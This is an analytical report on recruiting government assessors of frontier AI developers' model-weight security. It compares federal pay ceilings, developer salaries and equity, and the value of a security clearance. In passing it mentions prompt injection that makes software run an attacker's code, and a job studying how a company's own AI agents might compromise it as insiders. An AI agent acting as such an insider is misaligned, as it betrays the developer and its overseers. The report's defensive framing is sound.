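# Can governments pay for people able to judge AI developers' defenses against state attackers?

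## What the job requires and how public pay is set

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. State attackers (government intelligence or military services, and groups working for them) have good reason to want a copy. Governments have begun to ask whether developers could stop them. To find out, they need security assessors, who work for a public body and judge how well a developer's defenses would hold. Developers, defense contractors and intelligence agencies want to hire the same people, and governments usually have to base their salary offers on a fixed table.

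Theft is attractive because the thief gets a trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Both models are long out of date, but stealing a model still avoids the cost of training.

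### The assessor's task

A developer first documents how it protects its model weights, including who may access them, on which machines and behind which controls. The assessor reads those claims, tests as many as access allows, and then judges whether the defenses as a whole would keep out a state. That judgment is the hard part, because nobody can stage the real attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from the developers, describes the most capable attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A handful of testers with a few weeks on site can only sample what such an operation might try, and must reason about the rest.

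One control from that draft shows what the reasoning involves. Developers would keep weights in an enclave, an isolated group of machines whose outgoing connection is physically limited so that the weights can't be copied out quickly. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and at an illustrative rate of one megabit per second, a single terabyte would take about three months to leave. An assessor would want to know whether the limit is in the hardware or in a setting that an intruder could change. The assessor would also look for other copies, on a backup system or a researcher's machine, which RAND lists among the ways around a main defense. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, so the assessment would also have to cover the staff who carry the media and hold the keys.

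RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and warned that strong protection against one category does not protect against the others. An assessor, or more likely a team of them, therefore needs several kinds of experience. People who have broken into systems for a living know how to combine small weaknesses into a route to the weights. Detection specialists know what traces an intrusion leaves, and how little it proves to find none, since most advanced groups stay hidden for years. Insider threat specialists deal with bribes, extortion and job candidates planted by a foreign intelligence service. Assessors also need to know AI infrastructure because some attacks are specific to it, such as a prompt that makes the surrounding software run an attacker's code.

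A generalist auditor could most easily go wrong on hardware and cloud security. A developer might truthfully report that its Nvidia Blackwell chips run with their memory isolated from the rest of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues point out that this isolation depends on a protected area in a separate processor, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. An auditor working from a checklist would mark the control as present, while a specialist would ask who can open the server. Designs are also getting more unusual. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes "data diodes", devices that let data through in one direction only, along with mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The government needs someone who can tell whether those proofs cover the equipment that is actually installed.

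Seniority alone is not enough, because RAND found that some senior security experts do not know of certain tools that states possess, or presume them infeasible. Published cases are also a poor guide. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an assessor who relies on known incidents will be too lenient. Even RAND's own panel of 32 experts had gaps. Most of them commented on only a minority of the 38 attack methods, though this was partly because the researchers had asked them to concentrate on estimates they thought were mistaken. The experts agreed more about what weaker attackers can do than about what the strongest can do, and the strongest are the ones at issue here.

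A competent team therefore seems to need some members who learned the trade inside an intelligence or military service, or very close to one. Such people usually hold a security clearance (official permission to see classified information), and contractors pay for the clearance as well as the skills.

### Regulators and testing bodies

Public bodies that might employ assessors differ in whether they can require developers to provide information and access. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has this power. It has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures,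 and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on, so the Office can use these powers to check a provider's defenses.

The EU AI Office may have too few people. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but the panel only advises, and staff still have to make a finding and defend it against a company's lawyers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

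The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models only if their developers agree. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

Its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also works by agreement. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These evaluations mostly test whether a model can help with a cyberattack rather than whether someone can steal the model. The center borrows some of the expertise it lacks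 through a task force called TRAINS, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the center were asked to report informally to a White House office, which puts its independence in some doubt.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives the National Security Agency a leading role in a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This benchmark too concerns what models can do, and participation is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI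 Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

None of these US arrangements requires a developer to let a public assessor examine its defenses. Proposals to require this appeared in the last weeks of 2026. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities, to test whether safeguards protect models from theft. The draft SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside developers, while two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent verification organizations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

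The choice between these designs matters a good deal for recruitment. Governments would have to pay their own examiners government salaries. Private verifiers could set their own pay, but they would compete for staff with the public bodies that have to check their work.

### Grades, steps and the ceiling

Most governments base pay on the post and take little account of the person in it. Each post has a grade, which reflects how difficult and responsible the work is. Each grade has steps, which employees climb mainly through length of service, and no salary may exceed an overall ceiling. There is a reasonable case for this uniformity, since people doing equal work get equal pay, managers can't reward their friends, and a legislature can predict the wage bill. But it works badly for scarce occupations. An expert in breaking into hardware and a competent budget manager can be on the same grade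 and earn the same salary, although outside employers value them very differently.

The General Schedule, the US government's main pay scale, has 15 grades of ten steps each. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) says the pay and classification system behind it was designed in the 1940s for non-technical clerical work. The Partnership, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, wants Congress to replace that system with pay that varies by occupation and follows the market.

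In 2026, basic rates run from $22,584 at the bottom to $164,301 at grade 15, step 10, according to My Federal Retirement. Employees also receive a locality payment, a percentage of basic pay that depends on where they work. In the Washington area it is 33.94 percent, according to a summary of the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the government's central personnel agency. The highest Washington salary should therefore be about $220,065 ($164,301 × 1.3394).

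Nobody on the scale earns that, because the law limits General Schedule salaries, including locality payments, to the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate five-level scale for senior political appointees. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), OPM's memorandum to agencies, restates the limit, and OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists level IV at $197,200 for 2026. The limit lowers the top Washington salary by nearly $23,000.

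It also flattens the steps below. The Dallas figures in the following table come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, whose scale mirrors the General Schedule. The Washington figures are calculated from the top rate, because the steps within a grade are equal and step 10 is 30 percent above step 1.

| Grade 15 | Dallas salary | Washington salary without the ceiling | Washington salary with the ceiling |
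|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $160,836 | $169,279 | $169,279 |
| Step 5 | $182,282 | $191,850 | $191,850 |
| Step 6 | $187,644 | $197,493 | $197,200 |
| Step 8 | $197,200 | $208,779 | $197,200 |
| Step 10 | $197,200 | $220,065 | $197,200 |

In Washington, the last five steps of grade 15 all pay the same salary. Under the normal waiting periods, an employee takes eleven years to move from step 6 to step 10, and during that time gets a raise only when the ceiling rises. Where the locality payment exceeds about 41 percent, the top step of grade 14 also reaches the ceiling, so an employee at that step gets no raise from a promotion to grade 15. The locality payment in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is already above that level.

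Agencies with their own pay bands can run into the same limit. The *2026 Pay Tables* (2026) of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, show one Washington band starting at $127,582 and a more senior one starting at $161,667, with both ending at $197,200. In the Department of Commerce's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026), the top two intervals of the highest band for Alaska both start and end at $197,200.

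A few people can earn more than the ceiling. Senior-level and scientific posts, which are outside the 15 grades, pay from $151,661 to $209,600, or up to $228,000 where OPM has certified the agency's appraisal system, according to Kupor. A second limit caps the total of salary, bonuses and most other cash payments in a calendar year at $253,100 for most employees and $292,300 for senior staff under a certified system, which restricts how much a recruitment bonus can add. A general raise looks unlikely in the short run. My Federal Retirement projects that base and locality rates will stay frozen in 2027, though the government has not settled that year's ceiling.

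Direct-hire authority, often suggested as a remedy, speeds up hiring but doesn't change pay. Normally a federal agency must advertise a post, rate and rank the applicants, and give preference to military veterans. Where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, OPM can let an agency skip the ranking and the preference and make an offer to any qualified applicant. This can save months, which helps when a good candidate has other offers. But the new employee is still paid on the same grades and steps, under the same ceiling, so the authority won't help an agency that loses people over money.

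### Comparing one salary with another

The gap between public and private pay can look larger or smaller than it is, depending on which figures are compared. The $197,200 above is base pay, a fixed cash salary. Figures that circulate for jobs at frontier developers may be total compensation, which adds bonuses and equity, meaning shares that the employee earns in stages over several years and whose eventual value nobody knows at the time of hiring. Base pay should therefore be compared with base pay, and a total compensation figure is useful only if its parts are listed, so that a reader can see how much of it is cash.

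The year of a salary figure matters because AI salaries change quickly, while public pay scales move by a percent or so at a time. Salaries are best left in their original currencies, since exchange rates can shift by more than a typical annual raise. Tax and pensions also affect the comparison. EU staff pay a tax to the Union on their salaries instead of national income tax, so a gross salary in Brussels is worth more than the same gross salary at a Belgian company. US and British civil servants build up pensions that guarantee an income in retirement, which few technology companies offer, but a specialist who plans to stay in government for only two or three years will not gain much from one.

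## What frontier AI developers pay security staff

Security specialists at frontier developers earn base salaries higher than any on the General Schedule, and they usually also receive shares. California, New York and Washington State require employers to publish a pay range with each vacancy, so the salaries are fairly easy to establish. The shares are much harder to value, and since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 they may matter more than the salary.

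### Advertised base pay

OpenAI's infrastructure security team shares responsibility for guarding model weights. *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes work on everything from firmware and data centers to the storage and access routes for the weights, including isolating networks and encrypting checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Insider threat engineers look for staff who abuse their access or steal intellectual property, and *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* asks for at least five years' experience. *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* asks for at least seven. It is a senior post for someone who breaks into OpenAI's own systems, though the main targets are products such as the coding agent Codex. OpenAI also recruits cyber red-team specialists at noticeably lower salaries.

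Anthropic's closest match is an experimental team, described in *Security Labs Engineer* (2026). The listing includes projects such as running real research workloads under extreme isolation, and raises the question of what it would take to defend against a "tier-1 state adversary". Applicants should be comfortable with a success rate of about 30 percent. Anthropic also wants an investigator to question employees and analyze logs (*Insider Risk Investigator*) and threat intelligence engineers to watch for the state and criminal groups that target the company (*Security Engineer*).

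Two other jobs require similar skills but are less directly concerned with protecting model weights. Anthropic's *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* studies how outsiders might use the company's models to attack other people's systems. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) studies how the company's own AI agents, a newer kind of insider, might compromise it.

| Post | Developer | Advertised base pay | Month in 2026 |
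|---|---|---|---|
| Security labs engineer | Anthropic | $405,000–$485,000 | July |
| Offensive security engineer (senior) | OpenAI | $347,000–$490,000 | August |
| Threat intelligence engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–$405,000 | June |
| Offensive security research engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–$405,000 | April |
| Security researcher, AI agents as insiders | OpenAI | $293,000–$405,000 | May |
| Infrastructure security engineer | OpenAI | $266,000–$445,000 | September |
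| Insider threat engineer | OpenAI | $266,000–$385,000 | September |
| Insider risk investigator | Anthropic | $245,000–$305,000 | April |
| Cyber red-team specialist | OpenAI | $198,000–$320,000 | August |

All of these salaries are above the General Schedule's $197,200 ceiling, the lowest by only $800. The infrastructure security range starts 35 percent above the ceiling, and the two best-paid posts pay up to about two and a half times the ceiling.

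Developers pay most for experienced attackers and for engineers with unusually deep knowledge of areas such as firmware, hardware or cryptography. They pay insider-risk investigators much less. A government could therefore come closer to the market rate for someone to examine staff vetting than for someone to examine servers. This matters because a generalist is most likely to miss something in the hardware.

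Anthropic's typical security job pays somewhat less than the table suggests. Zero G Talent's *Security at Anthropic*, a tally of 19 of the company's vacancies, classes 17 of them as mid-level, with a median range of $290,000 to $345,000. The lower end of that range is still nearly $93,000 above the federal ceiling.

The developers are also looking for people with government experience. Anthropic would like its insider risk investigator to have worked on counterintelligence cases, and its Security Labs engineers to know classified networks or other isolated environments. OpenAI's senior offensive security post and Anthropic's threat intelligence post can both be based in Washington, so a federal employee there could take either without moving. Zero G Talent's list also includes Anthropic security vacancies in London and Zurich, so Anthropic competes with European public bodies for staff too.

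### Where advertisements mislead

The advertised ranges don't show what OpenAI would offer a particular candidate. According to OpenAI's advertisements, base pay depends on location, knowledge and experience, and the company may change it later. The top of the infrastructure security range is 67 percent above the bottom, which is wide enough to cover both a mid-level engineer and a much more senior one under the same job title. Location alone lowered the minimum in OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Security* (2025) from $405,000 in San Francisco, Seattle and New York to $364,500 in some other places.

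Job boards also misreport salaries. Ladders showed $130,000 to $180,000 for a Washington version of OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Security*, less than half of what OpenAI was advertising. Fast AI Jobs lists Anthropic's Security Labs salary as $405,000, which is only the bottom of the range in the advertisement on the same page. It seems to have done the same with Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026), which it lists at $320,000. On that page, the site reports a median of $210,000 for 112 security engineering vacancies at the employers it covers. If it routinely records only the bottom of each range, the true median is higher. Even so, Anthropic appears to pay far more than most employers that compete for security engineers in AI.

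Base pay has hardly changed since the summer, although the value of the shares changed in the autumn. OpenAI advertised its insider threat post at the same range in June and September 2026. In June it offered $266,000 to $445,000 for an engineer to secure its AI agents, and in September it offered the same for infrastructure security. Its highest offensive security salaries have been flat for longer. *Offensive Security Engineer, Hardware* (2025) had a maximum of $490,000 in October 2025, and so did the senior post in August 2026.

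### How equity works

A developer first grants the employee stock options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a set price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant, so it pays off only if the share's value rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which is worth something even if its value falls.

The employee doesn't own these shares yet. They vest in installments, commonly over four years, and often none vest in the first months. Anyone who leaves keeps the vested part and forfeits the rest. Vested options can lapse too, often about three months after departure, unless the former employee pays to turn them into shares.

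Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, lost his whole equity grant by leaving early. He told the news site Axios that employees had to stay six months before any equity vested, and he left after four (*Scoop*). He kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. OpenAI has since dropped its own six-month wait, according to the website StrongYes, so new employees there can leave sooner and still keep some equity.

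Neither company's advertisements give the size of a grant, so the figures in this example are assumed. Suppose a security engineer joins on a base salary of $320,000 and receives 16,000 restricted stock units when a share is worth $50. The units vest over four years at 1,000 a quarter, except that the first two installments vest together after six months. The grant is worth $800,000 on paper, or $200,000 a year, so base salary and equity together come to $520,000 a year.

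| Engineer leaves after | Units kept | Units forfeited | Forfeited value at $50 a share | Forfeited value at $100 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0 | 16,000 | $800,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 6 months | 2,000 | 14,000 | $700,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 2 years | 8,000 | 8,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 3 years | 12,000 | 4,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 4 years | 16,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

If the share price doubles, an engineer who leaves for a government job after two years gives up $800,000 in stock, as much as the entire grant was worth at the start, and also takes a cut in salary. If the price halves, the engineer gives up $200,000 in stock. A regulator's chances of hiring this person therefore depend heavily on the share price, which the regulator can't plan for. Waiting until the fourth year to recruit the engineer may not help much, since many technology companies make new grants before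 the old ones run out.

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, employees can sell their vested shares only in private deals, usually when the company allows it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its listing, notes that there had been no public market for its Class A shares. Some employees had already sold part of their holdings to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. After a listing, employees generally still can't sell until the end of a lock-up period, which lasts several months.

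OpenAI's staff still need a listing or a private sale to cash in their equity, as McMurray points out in *OpenAI outpaid quant trading firms in London last year*. A lock-up would follow a listing, and in September 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing that year, citing concerns about AI safety.

Anthropic began marketing its IPO shares on November 10 at an expected price of $70 to $78, and existing stockholders planned to sell less than 3 percent of the shares on offer (Anthropic, 2026). The final price was $83. The shares reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

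The $232.5 billion in that title is the value, at $83 a share, of all outstanding options and restricted stock units. That averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, but the average is nearly useless as a guide to security pay. As EconoTimes explains, the company published only totals, and the sum is before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The average exercise price is $2.91, which suggests that many of the options date from when Anthropic was a far smaller company. An engineer who joined in 2026 would not have options priced anywhere near that low.

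The restricted stock units better show what employees would lose by leaving, because none of those in the calculation had met their length-of-service condition when the company listed. The roughly 1.03 billion units were worth $85 billion at the listing price, or about $16 million per employee. Early staff and senior researchers surely hold much more than the average. But a security engineer with only a tenth of the average would forfeit about $1.6 million by leaving before any of it vested, which is more than eight years' salary at the federal ceiling.

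The listing could also help governments a little. An engineer who has sold several million dollars of vested shares can afford to take a public salary, and may want a different kind of work. Some people will give up unvested equity on principle, as Coxon did when he resigned, though he is one researcher and didn't leave for a government job. A former employee with vested shares may have to sell them before judging the company's defenses.

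### What the accounts show

The best evidence of what OpenAI pays comes from its London subsidiary, which has to file accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees that year and total staff costs of £258 million, up from £60.7 million in 2024. The 2025 total included £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share-based pay. Wages and salaries therefore averaged about £794,000 per employee, which is the source of the $1.04 million figure that has appeared in the press.

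These averages are much higher than the advertised salaries for security staff, probably for several reasons. "Wages and salaries" in company accounts normally includes cash bonuses. In August 2025 OpenAI gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to the Israeli news site CTech. If even a few recipients worked in London, their bonuses would have considerably raised an average taken over 110 people.

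The averages also depend on the mix of jobs. McMurray notes that 34 of the 110 worked in research and development. According to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, the London office also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams, and pay varies very widely, with the top packages going to AI researchers. The published averages don't separate out security staff, and there may have been very few of them.

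The £168 million for shares is an accounting expense, not money that employees could spend in 2025. Companies usually value a share award when they make it and spread the cost over the vesting period, so employees may eventually receive much more or much less.

Stock-based pay across OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, for a staff of about 4,000, according to the technology site TechSpot. Adjusted for inflation, that was seven times what Google reported in 2003, the year before it went public. OpenAI's security engineers plausibly receive substantial stock grants, but a few very large awards could produce the same average even if most employees received far less.

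Self-reported salaries could in principle show what developers pay security staff, since they describe real pay in particular jobs, but few are available. Zero G Talent's page on security at Anthropic has none. Such data would be biased in any case, because people choose whether to report and those with unusually good offers may be more likely to do so. Sites also often merge security with software engineering, which has more reports. Two employees with identical grants can report very different totals if one uses the share price at hiring and the other uses today's. Published salary ranges remain the better guide to cash pay, and nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the equity.

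### Star researchers and security staff

The largest pay packages in AI go to a small number of researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them salary and stock worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases as much as $1 billion, according to CTech. More than 20 people left OpenAI for rivals during this competition for staff, StrongYes reports, and in addition to the August bonuses, OpenAI responded with larger equity awards for senior researchers and engineers. A government that used these packages as its benchmark would conclude that it could not compete.

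Base salaries differ much less. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from AI, at $555,000 plus equity, according to StrongYes. That is only 13 percent above the maximum for a senior offensive security engineer. The extraordinary sums come from shares and one-off bonuses, and there is no good evidence that security engineers receive these on a similar scale. Developers have reason to value security staff highly. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards against model theft had delayed the training of a frontier model by more than a month, EconoTimes reports. An engineer who could shorten such a delay would be worth a great deal to the company, but it can hire one for a salary in the hundreds of thousands of dollars plus an equity grant of unknown size.

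For comparison, banks pay security specialists about as much as the federal pay ceiling. McMurray, in *The AI security specialists on $200k salaries in banks*, found JPMorgan offering $185,000 for a lead cybersecurity architect and Morgan Stanley offering up to $195,000 for jobs securing AI agents. A recruiter told him that each bank had at least five to ten such openings and that qualified people didn't want them, partly because of the pay. The recruiter also said small consultancies were offering up to four times as much as banks. That figure may be exaggerated, because the recruiter was anonymous and has an interest in higher salaries.

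McMurray also compares the bank salaries with the $1.04 million average at OpenAI in London, which makes OpenAI's pay look more than five times as high. OpenAI's insider threat post is a fairer comparison. Someone earning $195,000 at a bank would get 36 to 97 percent more in base pay there, plus equity. This smaller gap is apparently still enough to leave banks with unfilled posts at salaries that few federal employees can reach.

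## What a security clearance is worth in the contractor market

Defense contractors pay extra for people who already hold a security clearance. Pay surveys suggest a high-level one is worth about $30,000 a year, but much of that probably reflects the jobs cleared people do and where they work.

### Levels and sponsors

The US government classifies information by the harm that disclosure could cause. Disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage, as the job-board guide *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* explains. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), much of which is about intelligence sources and methods, requires a Top Secret clearance and a further approval. A person with both has a TS/SCI clearance. Some intelligence posts also require a polygraph. A counterintelligence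 polygraph covers matters such as espionage and foreign contacts, and a full-scope polygraph adds questions about personal conduct, such as drug use.

The closest British equivalents are Security Check and Developed Vetting. Security Check allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET, while Developed Vetting allows regular unsupervised access to TOP SECRET. For both, under the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, officials check criminal, credit and Security Service records. For Developed Vetting, they also review the applicant's finances in full, interview the applicant in detail and talk to referees.

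Individuals can't apply for a clearance themselves. In the US, a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide for federal contractors. In the UK, the department responsible for a post decides which level it needs. For defense contracts, the Ministry of Defence's project team starts the vetting, the defense minister Louise Sandher-Jones told Parliament (*Defence*, 2026). So an independent security researcher can't get cleared in advance in the hope of a government job.

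### Waiting times and lapses

Contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days, or about eight months, for a first Top Secret clearance, and 197 days for Secret. ClearanceJobs, a job board for cleared workers, attributes these figures to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations. For Top Secret, the investigation takes 97 days, and deciding whether to grant the clearance takes another 126.

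Government-wide averages are much shorter, but they are a poor guide to how long an experienced specialist joining a contractor would wait. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages of 148 days for Top Secret-level cases and 85 for Secret-level cases in January to March 2026, against targets of 75 and 40. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases and, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, include a very large number of military recruits.

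None of these numbers is very solid. The Government Accountability Office has reported that official data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight. The Performance Accountability Council's own publications for April to June 2026 give different totals for DCSA's pending cases, about 121,000 in the main report and more than 152,000 in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

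The council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted can start work before a final decision, because their agency can make a preliminary one, usually in less than a month. That estimate relies on incomplete reports from agencies. Starting work doesn't guarantee access to classified material, so an assessor who needs intelligence on state attackers might have little to do at first.

Britain aims to vet people faster. UK Security Vetting, the government's vetting service, aimed to complete 85 percent of Security Checks within 25 days and 85 percent of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In April 2022 it completed only 7 percent of Developed Vetting cases on time. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis later said the service was meeting all its targets (Jarvis (2025), in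 *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). He repeated this in April 2026 but declined to publish detailed figures, on national security grounds (Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*). The government reviews the targets regularly, so the 95-day figure may be out of date.

A clearance is tied to a job that needs it. In the US, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, which checks criminal and other records automatically. Continuous vetting ends when the person leaves cleared work, according to *The 24-Month Clock*, another job-board guide. Under the older rule, anyone away for more than 24 months needed a full new investigation. The new standards are more generous, according to the ClearanceJobs Blog. After a break of less than 36 months, a new questionnaire and fingerprints are enough if they raise no concerns, and after a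 break of 36 months to five years, DCSA makes only selected checks. Agencies that conduct investigations have until the end of September 2027 to adopt the new standards, so practice may vary until then.

The British rule is stricter. A clearance lapses when the employer reports that the holder has left, according to the government's *Aftercare and existing clearances*. A new employer can have it reinstated only within 12 months, and only if the person hasn't lived abroad for more than six months of the break.

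### Why contractors pay extra

A contractor typically bills the government for the hours its staff work. If the contract requires cleared staff, the contractor can't bill for someone still waiting for a clearance. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* warns employers that they also bear the cost if an employee's clearance later comes into question and the position goes unfilled.

Hiring someone who is already cleared avoids most of the wait. Within the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, DCSA takes about two days to approve a cleared worker's move to a new organization. A contractor that hires an uncleared engineer at $140,000 a year and pays full salary through a 243-day wait would spend about $93,000 during that time. If it expects engineers to stay for three years, it could pay a cleared one $31,000 a year more and break even. Few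 contractors would lose that much, since they can make a job offer conditional on clearance or give the engineer unclassified work in the meantime. Still, a large premium for cleared workers could make commercial sense.

The pool of cleared people is also limited. The US had 3.7 million at the end of fiscal year 2023, of whom about 1.26 million had Top Secret clearance and roughly 900,000 had access to SCI, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026). These totals include soldiers, linguists and administrators. Only a small fraction can break into a data center's hardware or judge whether others could, and a contractor can't quickly enlarge that group by sponsoring more people.

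### What cleared workers report earning

The most detailed pay data come from ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026). The site surveyed its users online between September and December 2025. Of 27,963 participants, 11,533 gave usable answers. ClearanceJobs excluded people who were unemployed, on active military duty or without a clearance, and those who reported compensation below $18,000 or above $400,000. Respondents reported their own total compensation, and the published method doesn't break this down into salary, bonuses and other parts.

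| Clearance or polygraph | Average total compensation, 2025 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department Secret | $107,439 | 31% |
| Defense Department Top Secret | $126,839 | 14% |
| Defense Department TS/SCI | $139,261 | 34% |
| Intelligence agency clearance | $165,063 | 7% |
| No current polygraph | $118,680 | 75% |
| Counterintelligence polygraph | $148,128 | 14% |
| Lifestyle or full-scope polygraph | $149,875 | 11% |

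People with a TS/SCI clearance reported earning $31,822, or 30 percent, more than people with a Secret clearance. Those who had passed a polygraph reported earning about $30,000 more than those who hadn't. The two gaps overlap because polygraphs are mostly for people who work with sensitive intelligence, so adding them would count part of the difference twice.

ClearanceJobs has a commercial interest in high figures. It sells recruiting services to employers of cleared workers, and the survey report ends with several advertisements for those services. Workers have more reason to use the site if they believe a clearance is valuable, and so do employers if they believe cleared staff are scarce. The averages may still be right, but the respondents are volunteers who already use a job board, so people content in their jobs may be missing.

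A more basic problem is that everyone in the sample has a clearance, so the survey can't measure the clearance premium, which is the difference between a cleared worker's pay and that of a similar worker without a clearance. The nearest comparison group is the 8 percent who still have a clearance but no longer do cleared work. They average $98,054, against $129,264 for contractors. ClearanceJobs treats the gap as a sign of what an active clearance is worth, but some of the group may have moved to an easier job or a cheaper city.

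### How much of the gap the clearance explains

ClearanceJobs was more cautious in 2018. *The Elusive but Definite Monetary Value of a Security Clearance* called it "virtually impossible" to put a specific value on a clearance, because pay also depends on the job, the employer, experience and location, but the site was certain that cleared workers earn more.

In its latest data, cleared software specialists average $155,223 and cleared logistics staff $96,091, a gap nearly twice as large as the one between TS/SCI and Secret. Senior staff earn about $29,000 more than mid-level staff, and respondents in Washington, Maryland and Virginia earn about $20,000 more than those elsewhere. If people with TS/SCI are more often senior software engineers near Washington, they would earn more even without a premium for the clearance itself.

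The following example uses invented figures, chosen to give averages close to the survey's. In it, everyone works in either software or logistics, and a TS/SCI clearance adds exactly $10,000 to pay in both.

| | Secret | TS/SCI |
|---|---|---|
| Software pay | $140,000 | $150,000 |
| Logistics pay | $85,000 | $95,000 |
| Share working in software | 40% | 80% |
| Share working in logistics | 60% | 20% |
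| Average pay | $107,000 | $139,000 |

The raw difference is $32,000, of which $22,000 is due to job mix. If pay stayed at the Secret level and the share of people in software rose from 40 to 80 percent, 40 percent of the group would move into jobs that pay $55,000 more, raising the average by $22,000. The remaining $10,000 is the pay difference between clearance levels within the same job. An employer who took the raw gap as the price of a clearance would overestimate it by a factor of more than three.

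Even the $10,000 might not all be due to the clearance. Suppose people with TS/SCI are 30 percentage points more likely than others in the same job to work near Washington, and that working there adds $20,000. Location would then account for another $6,000, leaving $4,000.

One could argue for a smaller correction, because some well-paid jobs exist only inside classified programs and a clearance may be what gets a person into them. For a young engineer deciding whether to seek cleared work, part of the $22,000 could be a real benefit of the clearance. But for a regulator trying to hire an experienced assessor, the pay difference within the same job is the better guide, because that person already has the skills to do well-paid work with or without a clearance.

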